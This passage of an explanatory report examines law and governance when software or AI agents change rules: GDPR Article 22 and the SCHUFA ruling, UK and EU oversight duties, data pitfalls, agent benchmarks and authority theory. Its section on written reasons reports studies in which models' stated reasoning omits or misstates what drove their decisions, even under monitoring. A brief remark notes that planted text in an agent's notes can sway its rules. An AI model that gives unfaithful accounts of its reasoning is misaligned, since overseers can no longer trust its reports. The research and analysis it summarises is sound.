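The tool could still influence which rules survive. Youngkin had told agencies to cut their regulatory requirements by 25%, and an agency with a quota to meet has reason to accept a suggested cut without much scrutiny. The state reported that it had already passed that target overall when he signed the order, so the reduction is not evidence that the tool works.

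Some of the tool's suggestions would be easier to check than others. If it reports that a regulation requires a licence fee of $100 where the statute allows only $80, a lawyer can compare the two texts in minutes. If it reports that two safety inspections duplicate each other, someone who knows the industry has to work out whether the second catches faults the first misses.

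## When the law treats software output as a decision

Calling a tool's output a suggestion, as in Virginia, does not settle its legal status. The European Union's highest court has ruled that a credit score can be a decision, even when the company that calculates it leaves banks to decide whether to lend. Most of the law on this question protects people from decisions about them as individuals, so it fits poorly with software that changes a rule.

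### The three conditions in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies only if there is a decision, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

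The first requirement is a decision, a term the GDPR does not define. Its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. Such processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or economic situation.

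Finally, the effect on the person must be serious enough. Refusing someone a state benefit qualifies because it changes their legal position. Refusing them a loan can also qualify, even if it doesn't change their legal position, because it can affect their life just as much.

If all three conditions hold, an organisation may make the decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

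### How a credit score became a decision

The leading case began when a bank refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving a negative report from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights, claiming they were trade secrets. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

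A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether Article 22 covered the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU examined the three conditions in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The score was profiling, and SCHUFA produced it automatically. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so the effect was significant. Calculating the score was therefore a decision in its own right, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

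The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ how it had calculated the score, and the bank could not explain because it did not know. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

After this judgment, calling an output a "recommendation" offers little protection if the people who receive it nearly always follow it. Suppose a bank receives 200 applications with low scores. If it refuses 196 of them, the score is in effect the decision. The case for treating it as one is much weaker if the bank reads the applicants' payslips and refuses 120. The CJEU set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement is not conclusive, since a careful loan officer might examine every file and reach the same result as the software.

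The finding about SCHUFA concerned only low scores, which could be decisive even if banks did not lend to everyone with a high score. ChatGPT's answers about the American humanities grants had a similar one-sided effect, but Article 22 would not protect museums or universities because it covers only individuals.

The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The German court doubted that national law provided one, because the law regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies calculate them.

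### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

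An organisation can now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions. It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

These safeguards apply only when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not define meaningful involvement, but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

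The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) proposes that the person involved should review the decision before it takes effect, understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result. The Australian aged-care assessors who could not override their tool would not meet the last condition. The consultation closed in May 2026, and the ICO plans to use the guidance in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

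The test applies to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. If an official checks 5% of an agent's cases, as in the earlier example, the other 95% are solely automated decisions. Designing the system does not count as involvement either, because it happens before any decision about a real person.

The UK's intelligence services are subject to a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives a person no opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an official could have stepped in but never did.

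The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement before a decision from human intervention afterwards, at the person's request. Offering an appeal, however good, therefore does not stop a decision from counting as solely automated. The distinction may be hard to apply in practice. The ICO's draft impact assessment of the guidance (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

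The ICO also seems to place the decision later in the process than the CJEU did. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of an insurer that infers from people's social media posts how safely they drive. It classifies the risk score as profiling, and setting a premium based on that score as automated decision-making. The CJEU might have treated the score itself as the decision. This difference matters most when one company produces the score and another decides what to do with it, as in SCHUFA's case. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

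### The EU's proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes would replace the Article 22 right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may make them. They would also allow an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then more easily justify deciding loan applications without them.

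National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were reluctant to change the structure of Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi welcomed their first compromise text, which appeared to drop these changes, according to its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) does not mention Article 22 in its account of the GDPR changes, which suggests that the governments have left the article largely unchanged, although a law firm's summary may omit details.

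Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply until the two sides agree on a new text.

### Oversight duties in the EU, Canada and Australia

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for essential public benefits.

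Organisations that use such systems also have duties under Article 26. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a paper funded by Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that most of these duties require care but do not guarantee a result. For example, an organisation must have competent overseers and monitoring, but need not guarantee that nobody will be harmed. The exception, which they regard as absolute, is the duty to suspend the system when there is reason to think it poses a risk. They also fear that such a detailed list of procedures will encourage box-ticking.

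None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them after Parliament approved a package of changes in June, as announced in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

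Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that help officials make administrative decisions as well as those that replace them, so a department cannot avoid it by calling its software decision support. Before using a system, the department must publish an assessment that rates the system's impact at one of four levels. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. Giving software the power to adjust a threshold would probably count as such a change, but each adjustment it then made probably would not.

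Australia has promised a general law on automated government decisions but does not yet have one. The Robodebt inquiry recommended a consistent legal framework for these decisions, ministers accepted the recommendation, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on it in late 2024. In mid-2026 iTnews was still reporting that the federal government was moving to regulate. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform to privacy law will require agencies and larger companies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make. The reform does not require them to involve a person in those decisions.

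### A new threshold is not a decision about anyone

When version C of the benefits example lowers the review threshold from 0.30 to 0.27, 100 more people face a review, including the claimant who scored 0.28. Three things happen that Monday, and each has a different status under Article 22.

| Step | Whom it concerns | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives her a score of 0.28 | Her | Profiling, and possibly a decision if the score largely determines the outcome |
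| The software moves the threshold to 0.27 | Everyone with a claim that week | Not a decision about an individual |
| The software sends her a review notice | Her | A decision, which Article 22 covers if the effect is significant |

A notice that only asks for a payslip may not be significant, but one that holds up her payment probably is. Under the British rules, she could then ask for a person to look at her case. That person would find that her score was correct and above the threshold, and might excuse her from the review, but the other 99 people would still face one and the threshold would stay at 0.27. She might at least learn that the threshold had moved by using her right to information about the system's logic.

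The British rules would treat the notices in version B, where an official sets the threshold, the same way as those in version C, because no official looked at the individual claims in either case. The claimant's rights don't depend on whether a person or a program chose the threshold, which is what distinguishes the two versions.

One example in the ICO's guidance comes close to this distinction. A shop decides which payment cards it accepts, and its software rejects the others. The ICO regards this as the shop's decision because the software only applies a rule that a person has set. That reasoning would no longer work if the software changed the list every week in response to fraud, since no person would have chosen that week's list. But the ICO also expects an automated decision to involve evaluating the individual, which the software would still not be doing, and the guidance does not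 resolve this case.

Some rule changes are even less directly about individuals. Aave's price cap applied to the value of a token, without assessing anyone's personal characteristics. A right to contest the faulty update would also have come too late for borrowers who had already lost their collateral to traders.

The AI Act does better here in principle because its oversight duties cover the running system, including rules that change from week to week. But the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, such as the part of version C that resets the threshold. The risk model might therefore count as AI while the program that changes the policy, taken alone, does not.

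### Setting goals and choosing solutions

Reed and colleagues borrow a distinction between goal autonomy, the freedom to choose what to pursue, and solution autonomy, the freedom to choose how to pursue it. They say only the human user has goal autonomy, but the user grants solution autonomy to an agentic system. In version C, the office chose the goal of keeping its reviewers fully occupied and delegated the solution to the software, which chose 0.27.

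To a claimant, however, the solution is the rule applied to their claim, so choosing it is a policy decision. Reed and colleagues mainly worry that solution autonomy makes a system unpredictable, but even a predictable system like version C can change how a hundred people are treated at once.

Whether something counts as a goal or a solution also depends on where one starts. Suppose ministers told the office to reduce errors in benefit payments, and the office decided that the best way was to keep its reviewers fully occupied. Keeping them occupied is then the office's solution and the software's goal. A more capable system might receive the ministers' instruction directly and choose its own measure of success. People would still set the goal, but the software would make a choice that the office used to make. The distinction is therefore useful only if the goal is described precisely.

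An organisation that leaves the solution to software remains responsible under data protection law. Reed and colleagues argue that an organisation that lets an agent decide how to use personal data has itself decided how to use it. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the regulator rejected this defence. A regulator could examine version C as a whole, because the GDPR's general requirements, such as fairness and accuracy, apply to all processing of personal data, not only to Article 22 decisions.

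### Other laws that could reach the rule

Public law limits who may exercise a power that a statute gives to a particular official, as the ruling on the humanities grants illustrates. An office could face a similar challenge if it let software set a figure that the law requires a minister to set. The challenge would be weaker if the software set a review threshold, which managers can usually choose as part of running the office.

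Software also raises the question of whether anyone has made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on his tax debt. Two of the three judges held that there had been no decision to waive it, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Some Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a program's decisions as the official's own. Without such a provision, a claimant might argue that a threshold no official chose has no legal force, but the office might answer that there is no decision for a court to review.

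Governments also have duties to publish their policies. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining foreign prisoners under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. A benefits office that published a threshold of 0.30 but used 0.27 could face a similar challenge. The office could reasonably argue against publishing the exact figure, since dishonest claimants could try to stay just below it, but it could still publish the method, the goal and the range within which the threshold may move.

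Consultation is harder to combine with weekly changes. American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it, with exceptions for internal procedures and general statements of policy. If the public had 60 days to comment, version C would have changed its threshold eight times before the period closed. The office would therefore have to consult once on the method for setting the threshold, rather than on each change.

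Discrimination law suits the problem better because it already applies to rules. In Britain and the EU, a rule that seems neutral can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without a good reason. If most of the seasonal workers who score around 0.28 belonged to one ethnic minority, they could challenge the lower threshold itself, not just their individual notices. To prove the disadvantage, they would need figures that only the office has, and the threshold might have changed again by the time they obtained them.

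Company directors remain responsible for supervising work they delegate. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires them to use independent judgement and reasonable care, so directors who let an AI agent change credit limits without monitoring it might be in breach. But they owe these duties to the company, so a customer whose limit falls cannot normally enforce them.

Financial regulators have more direct powers. The Financial Conduct Authority sets outcomes that British financial firms must achieve in how they treat customers, and some senior managers are personally responsible for those outcomes. The regulator could therefore act against a harmful credit-limit rule without first identifying a decision about one customer. Reed and colleagues thought its earlier publications suggested that it was unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but a review the regulator published in 2026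 left the question to future reform.

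## How the systems reason from records, compared

A court or regulator judging a changed rule has to work out how the software arrived at it. The five systems covered in most detail so far arrived at their rule changes in quite different ways.

| System and method | What it takes from the records | What it cannot learn from them | How an error appears | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling: optimisation over a predictive model | Sensor readings and past settings | The effect of settings nobody has used | Wasted energy, or a temperature outside the limits | Mostly 5 to 15 minutes |
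| Border tests: learning by trial | Entry forms and recent test results | Whether an untested traveller was infected | Fewer positive tests than another allocation would have found | A day or two for tested travellers, perhaps never for the rest |
| Lending: fixed calculation under limits | A week-old exchange rate and some stored values | Whether the resulting price cap makes sense | Forced sales of borrowers' collateral | Seconds |
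| Grants: classification of text | One short description per grant | The project's merit, or what officials meant by "DEI" | An absurd reason in a spreadsheet | At once if someone reads it, otherwise months later in court |
| Shop: open-ended reasoning with tools | Messages, notes, stock and sales figures | Whether a customer's story is true | A sale at a loss, or a rule the agent forgets | Days to months |

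The cooling software had the easiest task because a meter showed its mistakes. Aave's price-cap agent did not learn from its results. ChatGPT labelled projects by whether they related to diversity. No later result could confirm those labels, so only a reader who knew the field could tell that one was wrong.

The shop's agent changed prices, stock and discounts at once, so it was impossible to tell from its sales figures which change had helped. Only the cooling and border systems tried uncertain options to find out what would happen.

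### Why a good prediction can lead to a bad policy

Past records can show that two things occur together without showing what would happen if the organisation changed one of them. Suppose a clinic phones the 1,000 clients most likely to miss an appointment, and 40% of them still miss it. Among the clients who get no call, only 20% do. Software meant to reduce missed appointments finds that clients who get calls miss them twice as often, so it ends the calls, even though the clinic chose those clients because they were already more likely to miss.

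The figures are correct, but the clinic called these clients because they were at high risk of missing appointments. To measure the calls' effect, it runs a trial that randomly chooses which high-risk clients get a call. Clients who get a call miss 40% of their appointments, compared with 50% for those who don't get one. Ending the calls would therefore raise the number of missed appointments from about 400 to 500 for every 1,000 high-risk clients.

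The difference in the records combines two things:

observed difference = effect of the calls + difference in starting risk

+20 points = −10 points + 30 points

Without calls, high-risk clients would miss 50% of appointments and other clients would miss 20%. This gap is large enough to hide the benefit of the calls.

The 40% figure is still the right prediction for working out how many appointments the clinic can safely double-book among clients who get calls, but it is the wrong figure for deciding whether to call. The engineers who tested cooling software with Trane had a similar problem when their networks predicted energy use well but ignored the settings.

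Chance would rarely produce a gap of 10 points in a trial with 500 clients in each group, but it easily could with 50 in each. The trial's result also applies only to high-risk clients, and calling the others might achieve nothing.

A clinic that cannot run a trial may find a fair comparison in its records. If the phones were down for a week, it can compare the high-risk clients who got no call that week with those from an ordinary week. It can also compare clients just above and just below the cut-off for a call, who should be nearly alike, though this shows the call's effect only for clients near the cut-off. If the records contain no comparison of this kind, more of the same records will not help.

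### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Another weakness of administrative data, which also affected version C of the benefits example, is that an organisation often learns the outcome only for the cases it checks. Suppose a tax office oversees 1,000 cafés and 1,000 online sellers. One in ten of each group is committing fraud, but the office doesn't know this. Its inspectors have always concentrated on cafés. Last year they inspected 200 cafés and 10 online sellers, and found 20 frauds among the cafés and none among the online sellers.

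If software counts every trader without a recorded fraud as honest, it calculates fraud rates of 2% for cafés and 0% for online sellers, both far too low. If it counts only the traders that inspectors visited, it gets 10% for cafés, which is right, and still 0% for online sellers. But the ten inspections of online sellers would find no fraud about a third of the time even if the true rate were 10%. The 10% figure for cafés is right only because the inspectors happened to choose typical cafés. If they had acted on tip-offs, it would have been too high.

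Seedat, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?* that current agents treat data preparation as a checklist and don't check why a value is missing. In their medical example, an agent fills in missing blood-pressure readings with the population average, although whether a reading is missing depends on how ill the patient is. A model trained on the completed table then underestimates the risk of death. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake.

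### When the system's choices shape its own data

The tax office's problem gets worse if the software uses last year's results to choose this year's inspections. In year 2 it assigns all 210 inspections to cafés, because the recorded frauds are there. In year 3 fraud among online sellers doubles to 20%, but the records still contain none. The table gives the expected average results with and without 60 of the 210 inspections being picked at random from all traders.

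| Year and method | True fraud rate, cafés and online | Inspections, cafés and online | Frauds found, cafés and online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2, follow past results | 10%, 10% | 210, 0 | 21, 0 |
| Year 3, follow past results | 10%, 20% | 210, 0 | 21, 0 |
| Year 3, with 60 random checks | 10%, 20% | 180, 30 | 18, 6 |
| Year 4, after the office responds | 10%, 20% | 30, 180 | 3, 36 |

Without random checks, nothing in the data would lead the software to inspect an online seller again. Each year's results would seem to confirm its choice, and an auditor who looked only at the inspection records would see a good success rate. With random checks, the office finds six frauds among 30 online sellers. The true fraud rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%, but the result is enough to justify a closer look.

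Random checks can use up inspections that would find more fraud elsewhere. If only 1% of online sellers were committing fraud, the 30 inspections there would usually find nothing, and the office would miss about three frauds it could have found in cafés. The checks would also inconvenience honest traders. Greece's border system involved a similar trade-off, using about 40% of its tests to explore.

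The office has to mark which inspections were random, because mixing them with the targeted ones would bring back the original distortion. If it does, it can also compare the later tax returns of randomly inspected traders with those of similar traders it left alone, to learn whether an inspection makes people more honest. But random checks can't reveal a fraud that inspectors fail to recognise.

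### How well language-model agents analyse data

A language-model agent that adjusts a policy first has to get the right figures from the organisation's records. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 104 questions about 17 collections of data. Every question requires more than one database. The researchers interviewed six companies that were building such agents, then reproduced the kinds of data problems they heard about. In the collection on American federal spending, for example, one contract's value might appear as "1.5M" and another's in words.

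The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly on the first try, averaged across the collections. It scored 50% on federal spending. When it had five tries at each question, at least one answer was right 70% of the time, but an office without an answer key would not know which answer was right.

About nine in ten wrong answers came from a bad plan or a faulty calculation, and about one in ten from using the wrong data. In one medical collection, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", so it recorded the wrong sex for some patients. The federal spending data had corrupted contract numbers. When the researchers removed their warning about this, the agents checked less, missed the corruption and gave wrong answers.

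Systems score higher on some older tests, in which a model only has to write one database query. Ma and colleagues note that the best systems score 91% on one of these tests. They also cite a study that found errors in more than half the questions in two others, so high scores on such tests are somewhat suspect.

Clean records can also mislead, because the rule for reading them may be in a memo. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies whose tables, policies and documents change over time. In one, a memo excludes staff-discounted sales from revenue, and nothing in the sales table shows this. Models that saw only the structure of the tables failed. Giving them a single relevant document raised accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points, and letting them search in several steps added another 12 to 20. The best agents matched the reference answers in up to 94% of runs, but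 every model had trouble with harder questions that combined several changes. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Google, generated the data, so real companies' records may be less orderly.

Unlike the previous two tests, *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) covers what would happen if the organisation changed something. Each task has a short story about what affects what, a table of artificial data and a question whose answer the researchers know. Some questions cannot be answered from the data, and the right response is to decline. On the more realistic of two exams, GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks marked right or wrong, while the other 11 models passed between 59% and 81%.

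The most common reasoning error was claiming that the data could establish an effect when it could not. Models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly still declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. Their uncertainty ranges were also too narrow, even around good estimates. At the clinic, a model making these errors might report that calls increase missed appointments by 19 to 21 points, when the records alone cannot establish the effect of calls. The test is also easier than an office's own problem in one respect, because the story specifies which factors matter.

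A fixed procedure may help a model infer causes from records. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered the true effect in nine of ten artificial datasets when it followed a structured workflow. The workflow's developers ran this test and set the analysis plan beforehand, so the model did not have to decide what to compare.

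Choosing what to try is harder. In the main test of *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, has fallen. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and run 15 experiments to find a remedy. Its recommendation passes if it achieves at least 90% of the best known remedy's improvement.

GPT-6 Astra found a remedy that passed in 53% of cases, and in 43% it also explained the cause correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 did both in 17% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in fewer than 4%. GPT-6 Astra solved 56% of the cases with misleading records, like the reminder calls, and Opus 5.5 solved 38%. No model solved more than 6% of the cases with two independent causes, or of those where a treatment helped one group and harmed another, as public policies often do.

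A simple script did nearly as well as the best agent. It ranked the controls by how closely they tracked the output, tested the most promising ones and fixed just over half of the systems. Running experiments seems to have mattered more than the sophistication of the system running them. However, Chen and colleagues assigned each control's role at random, so general knowledge was no help. In a real clinic, a model could use general knowledge, such as the fact that a reminder is unlikely to make people forget.

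The leaderboards for these tests rank models against one another but include no score for human analysts. Two members of Ma and colleagues' team independently solved every question to check the answer key, so specialists can answer the questions given enough time. But nobody has shown how often an ordinary analyst would get them right, and it would be wrong to assume the figure is 100%.

### Whether written reasons can serve as the record

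With a numerical system, the calculation can serve as the record of a decision because it produced the result. Anyone can multiply 1.1572 by 1.03 and get the ratio that Aave's agent stored. A language model's written reasons, like the recorded "thoughts" in the Emirati log, may leave out what affected its answer. An organisation that files those reasons as the record of what the model decided or changed may therefore have an incomplete record. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

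The most encouraging evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models short records, such as an employee's age, pay and department, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Five other models then predicted what the first would decide about a similar record, with and without seeing the explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is

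(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors and scores 25%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also raised accuracy more than explanations other models wrote for the same decisions, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

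However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men, and its explanation was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A record of the first explanation would have contained a principle that the model did not follow.

Some stated reasons are false, and a clerk could check them. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between short profiles, mostly of films and people, and say what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained the detail that the model called missing. Rastogi then added details that really were missing and asked again. In one set of runs, this changed the choice more often than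 adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not replicate with a second group of models. The 32% may not apply to the leading models, which are much larger than the ones tested.

A model's written reasoning can also omit something that influenced its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested hiring, loan and university admission decisions, and found factors that changed models' hiring decisions without appearing in their written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted hints about a user's preferences, such as political views, and looked at the cases in which the answer followed the hint. All 15 models were less likely to write that they were adapting the answer when the hint came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. They were also less likely to do so when they had to infer the preference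 from raw emails or notes than when they read a summary. The gap between tool and message ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

This is a concern for administrative use because an office agent gets most of its information from raw records through tools. But the experiment was about opinions rather than decisions about cases, and another language model judged the transcripts. A second judge found higher rates of disclosure but the same overall pattern.

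Running the model again may not show what happened either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, and that asking for an explanation may affect the decision. An office that requests reasons only during an audit might therefore be auditing a system that behaves differently from the one its clients deal with.

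Developers give buyers little help in judging whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure and present them differently, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety framework reports.

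An office can store the exact input and the model version alongside the log of the agent's actions. It can also test a stated reason. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is low income, staff can raise the income in a copy of the application and run it several times. If the refusal rate doesn't change, low income was probably not the deciding factor.

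## Who controls policy when software can change it

In most of the cases so far, someone kept the right to overrule the software or switch it off, but at the NEH and Aave that right did little to prevent the harm. Having the right to decide is different from controlling what happens, and economists developed a theory of this difference long before software could change rules.

### The right to decide and control of the decision

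*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have rights over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The superior finds out what each project would bring with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because she might choose something worse by herself. His view therefore prevails with probability

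e × (1 − E)

Software that adjusts a policy always has a proposal, so the probability that it has one (e) is 1. If a manager investigates one change in ten, the probability that she investigates a given change (E) is 0.1. The software therefore decides e × (1 − E) = 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9, or nine in ten, of the changes, even though the manager signs all of them.

She may have good reason to investigate so few. Let B be the value to her of the best available change, and let a be the average share of that value she gets from the software's proposal. With e = 1, her expected benefit before the cost of investigating is

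E × B + (1 − E) × a × B

Suppose the best change is worth B, and the software's proposals bring a fraction a of that on average. The person who approves them then gains (1 − a) × B on average by investigating a change, so she has less reason to check the software the better it usually performs. For example, if the best change is worth $1,000 and the software's proposals bring $950 on average, investigating one gains her $50. If that takes $200 of staff time, it is cheaper to approve the proposal unread.

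The manager needs to know a to make this calculation. She knows it in the model, but in a real office she would have to learn it by investigating, so a manager who has stopped investigating may not notice when the proposals get worse. An average also doesn't show rare, large losses. Proposals that gain $1,000 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and lose $49,000 in the other also average $950, but the office or its clients may be unable to bear that loss.

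Aghion and Tirole show that superiors also lose real authority when they have many subordinates or little time. In their example, a product will soon be obsolete and every day spent investigating is a day of lost sales, so the shorter the product's life, the less thorough the check. A review threshold that lasts a week is similar. If a manager takes until Thursday to examine Monday's change, most of the week's notices have already gone out.

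The nine-in-ten figure gives every change equal weight. If a hundred changes affect 10,000 claimants and the ten largest affect 6,000 of them, a manager who investigates those ten has informed control over how the office treats 60% of the people affected. But she must first recognise which changes are important, and an important change can look small. The stored ratio in Aave's faulty update rose by no more than the permitted 3%.

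A superior can also let the subordinate act and step in afterwards. In the model, she reverses a project only when the expected gain is greater than the cost of reversing it. Suppose recalling a week's review notices would cost the benefits office $10,000, and a bad threshold would waste $4,000 of the office's own money and cost claimants $30,000 through delayed payments. An office that counts only its own losses would let the notices stand.

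### Where software differs from a subordinate

The subordinate in the theory has interests of his own, such as a better career or an easier job. Giving him formal authority can therefore be worthwhile, because he puts more effort into finding good projects if nobody can overrule him. A program does not have to be motivated this way, so one of the theory's main reasons for delegating does not apply. The remaining reasons are mostly practical, such as speed and the cost of staff time.

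A program's proposals can still differ from what the manager wants, but only because of the objective someone wrote or the program's errors. In version C of the benefits example, a manager might have cared more about finding errors than about keeping reviewers busy. A contractor that writes the objective or tunes the calculation does have interests of its own, so the theory fits the contractor better than the program.

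The theory also assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing recommends doing nothing, because a project chosen blindly could hurt him too. A proposal is therefore evidence that he has done the work. But many programs produce a number whether or not the data support it. Suppose a program proposes a change every week, its data are adequate in 80% of weeks, and the manager investigates one change in ten. She then accepts a well-founded change without investigating it in 72% of weeks and a poorly founded one in 18%. Designers can reduce the 18% by making the program withhold changes when its data are old or uncertain, as Google did with low-confidence cooling actions.

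### From the caseworker to the designer

Computers had already shifted control over policy once. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this shift in two Dutch agencies. It starts from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of street-level bureaucrats, officials who deal directly with the public and have considerable discretion. Lipsky argued that these officials' routines and decisions effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature wrote.

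Officials once used their own judgment to award Dutch student grants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They awarded a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When a head of department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that the student could pay for his own education.

The agency brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. To automate each step, the agency had to standardise the steps before it, which left officials with less and less to judge. By the early 1980s the officials still had formal authority but had lost most of their real authority. They could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they "merely pressed a button". This lasted for several years, until a new law in 1986 set out the assessment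 in detail and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials.

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded most offences and a central agency's computer sent out the fines. Drivers could still appeal to a prosecutor, but the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

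Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had passed to the system designers, legal staff and computer experts who turned statutes into definitions and decision trees. This work involved real choices. For example, an administrative court later rejected the way they had translated the rules on students' travel expenses into the grant system. Because such choices shape general rules, Bovens and Zouridis think they should be under political control. They suggest that parliament should be able to check the digital version of a law, that agencies should publish their decision trees, and that hardship clauses should cover people whose circumstances do not fit.

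When software revises its own rules, the designer's choices affect people less directly. The court could reject the travel-expenses rule because the rule stayed the same long enough for someone to challenge it. The designer of version C never chose the threshold of 0.27, and she may not know what thresholds her procedure will set in future.

The proposed remedies would have to change too. A claimant could not learn this week's threshold from a published decision tree. A parliamentary committee would need to examine the program's objective and operating bounds, and could ask the office to run the program on several years of old claims to see which thresholds it would have set. With a language-model agent, even this review would be incomplete, because anyone who can add text to the agent's notes or messages may influence the rule.

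### Gains and losses by role

The table sets out how control is likely to shift when an organisation lets software adjust a policy.

| Role | Control they may gain | Control they may lose |
|---|---|---|
| People who write the objective | Influence over every later change | The chance to approve each rule before it applies |
| People who set the operating bounds | A limit that holds when nobody is watching | The choice of setting within the bounds |
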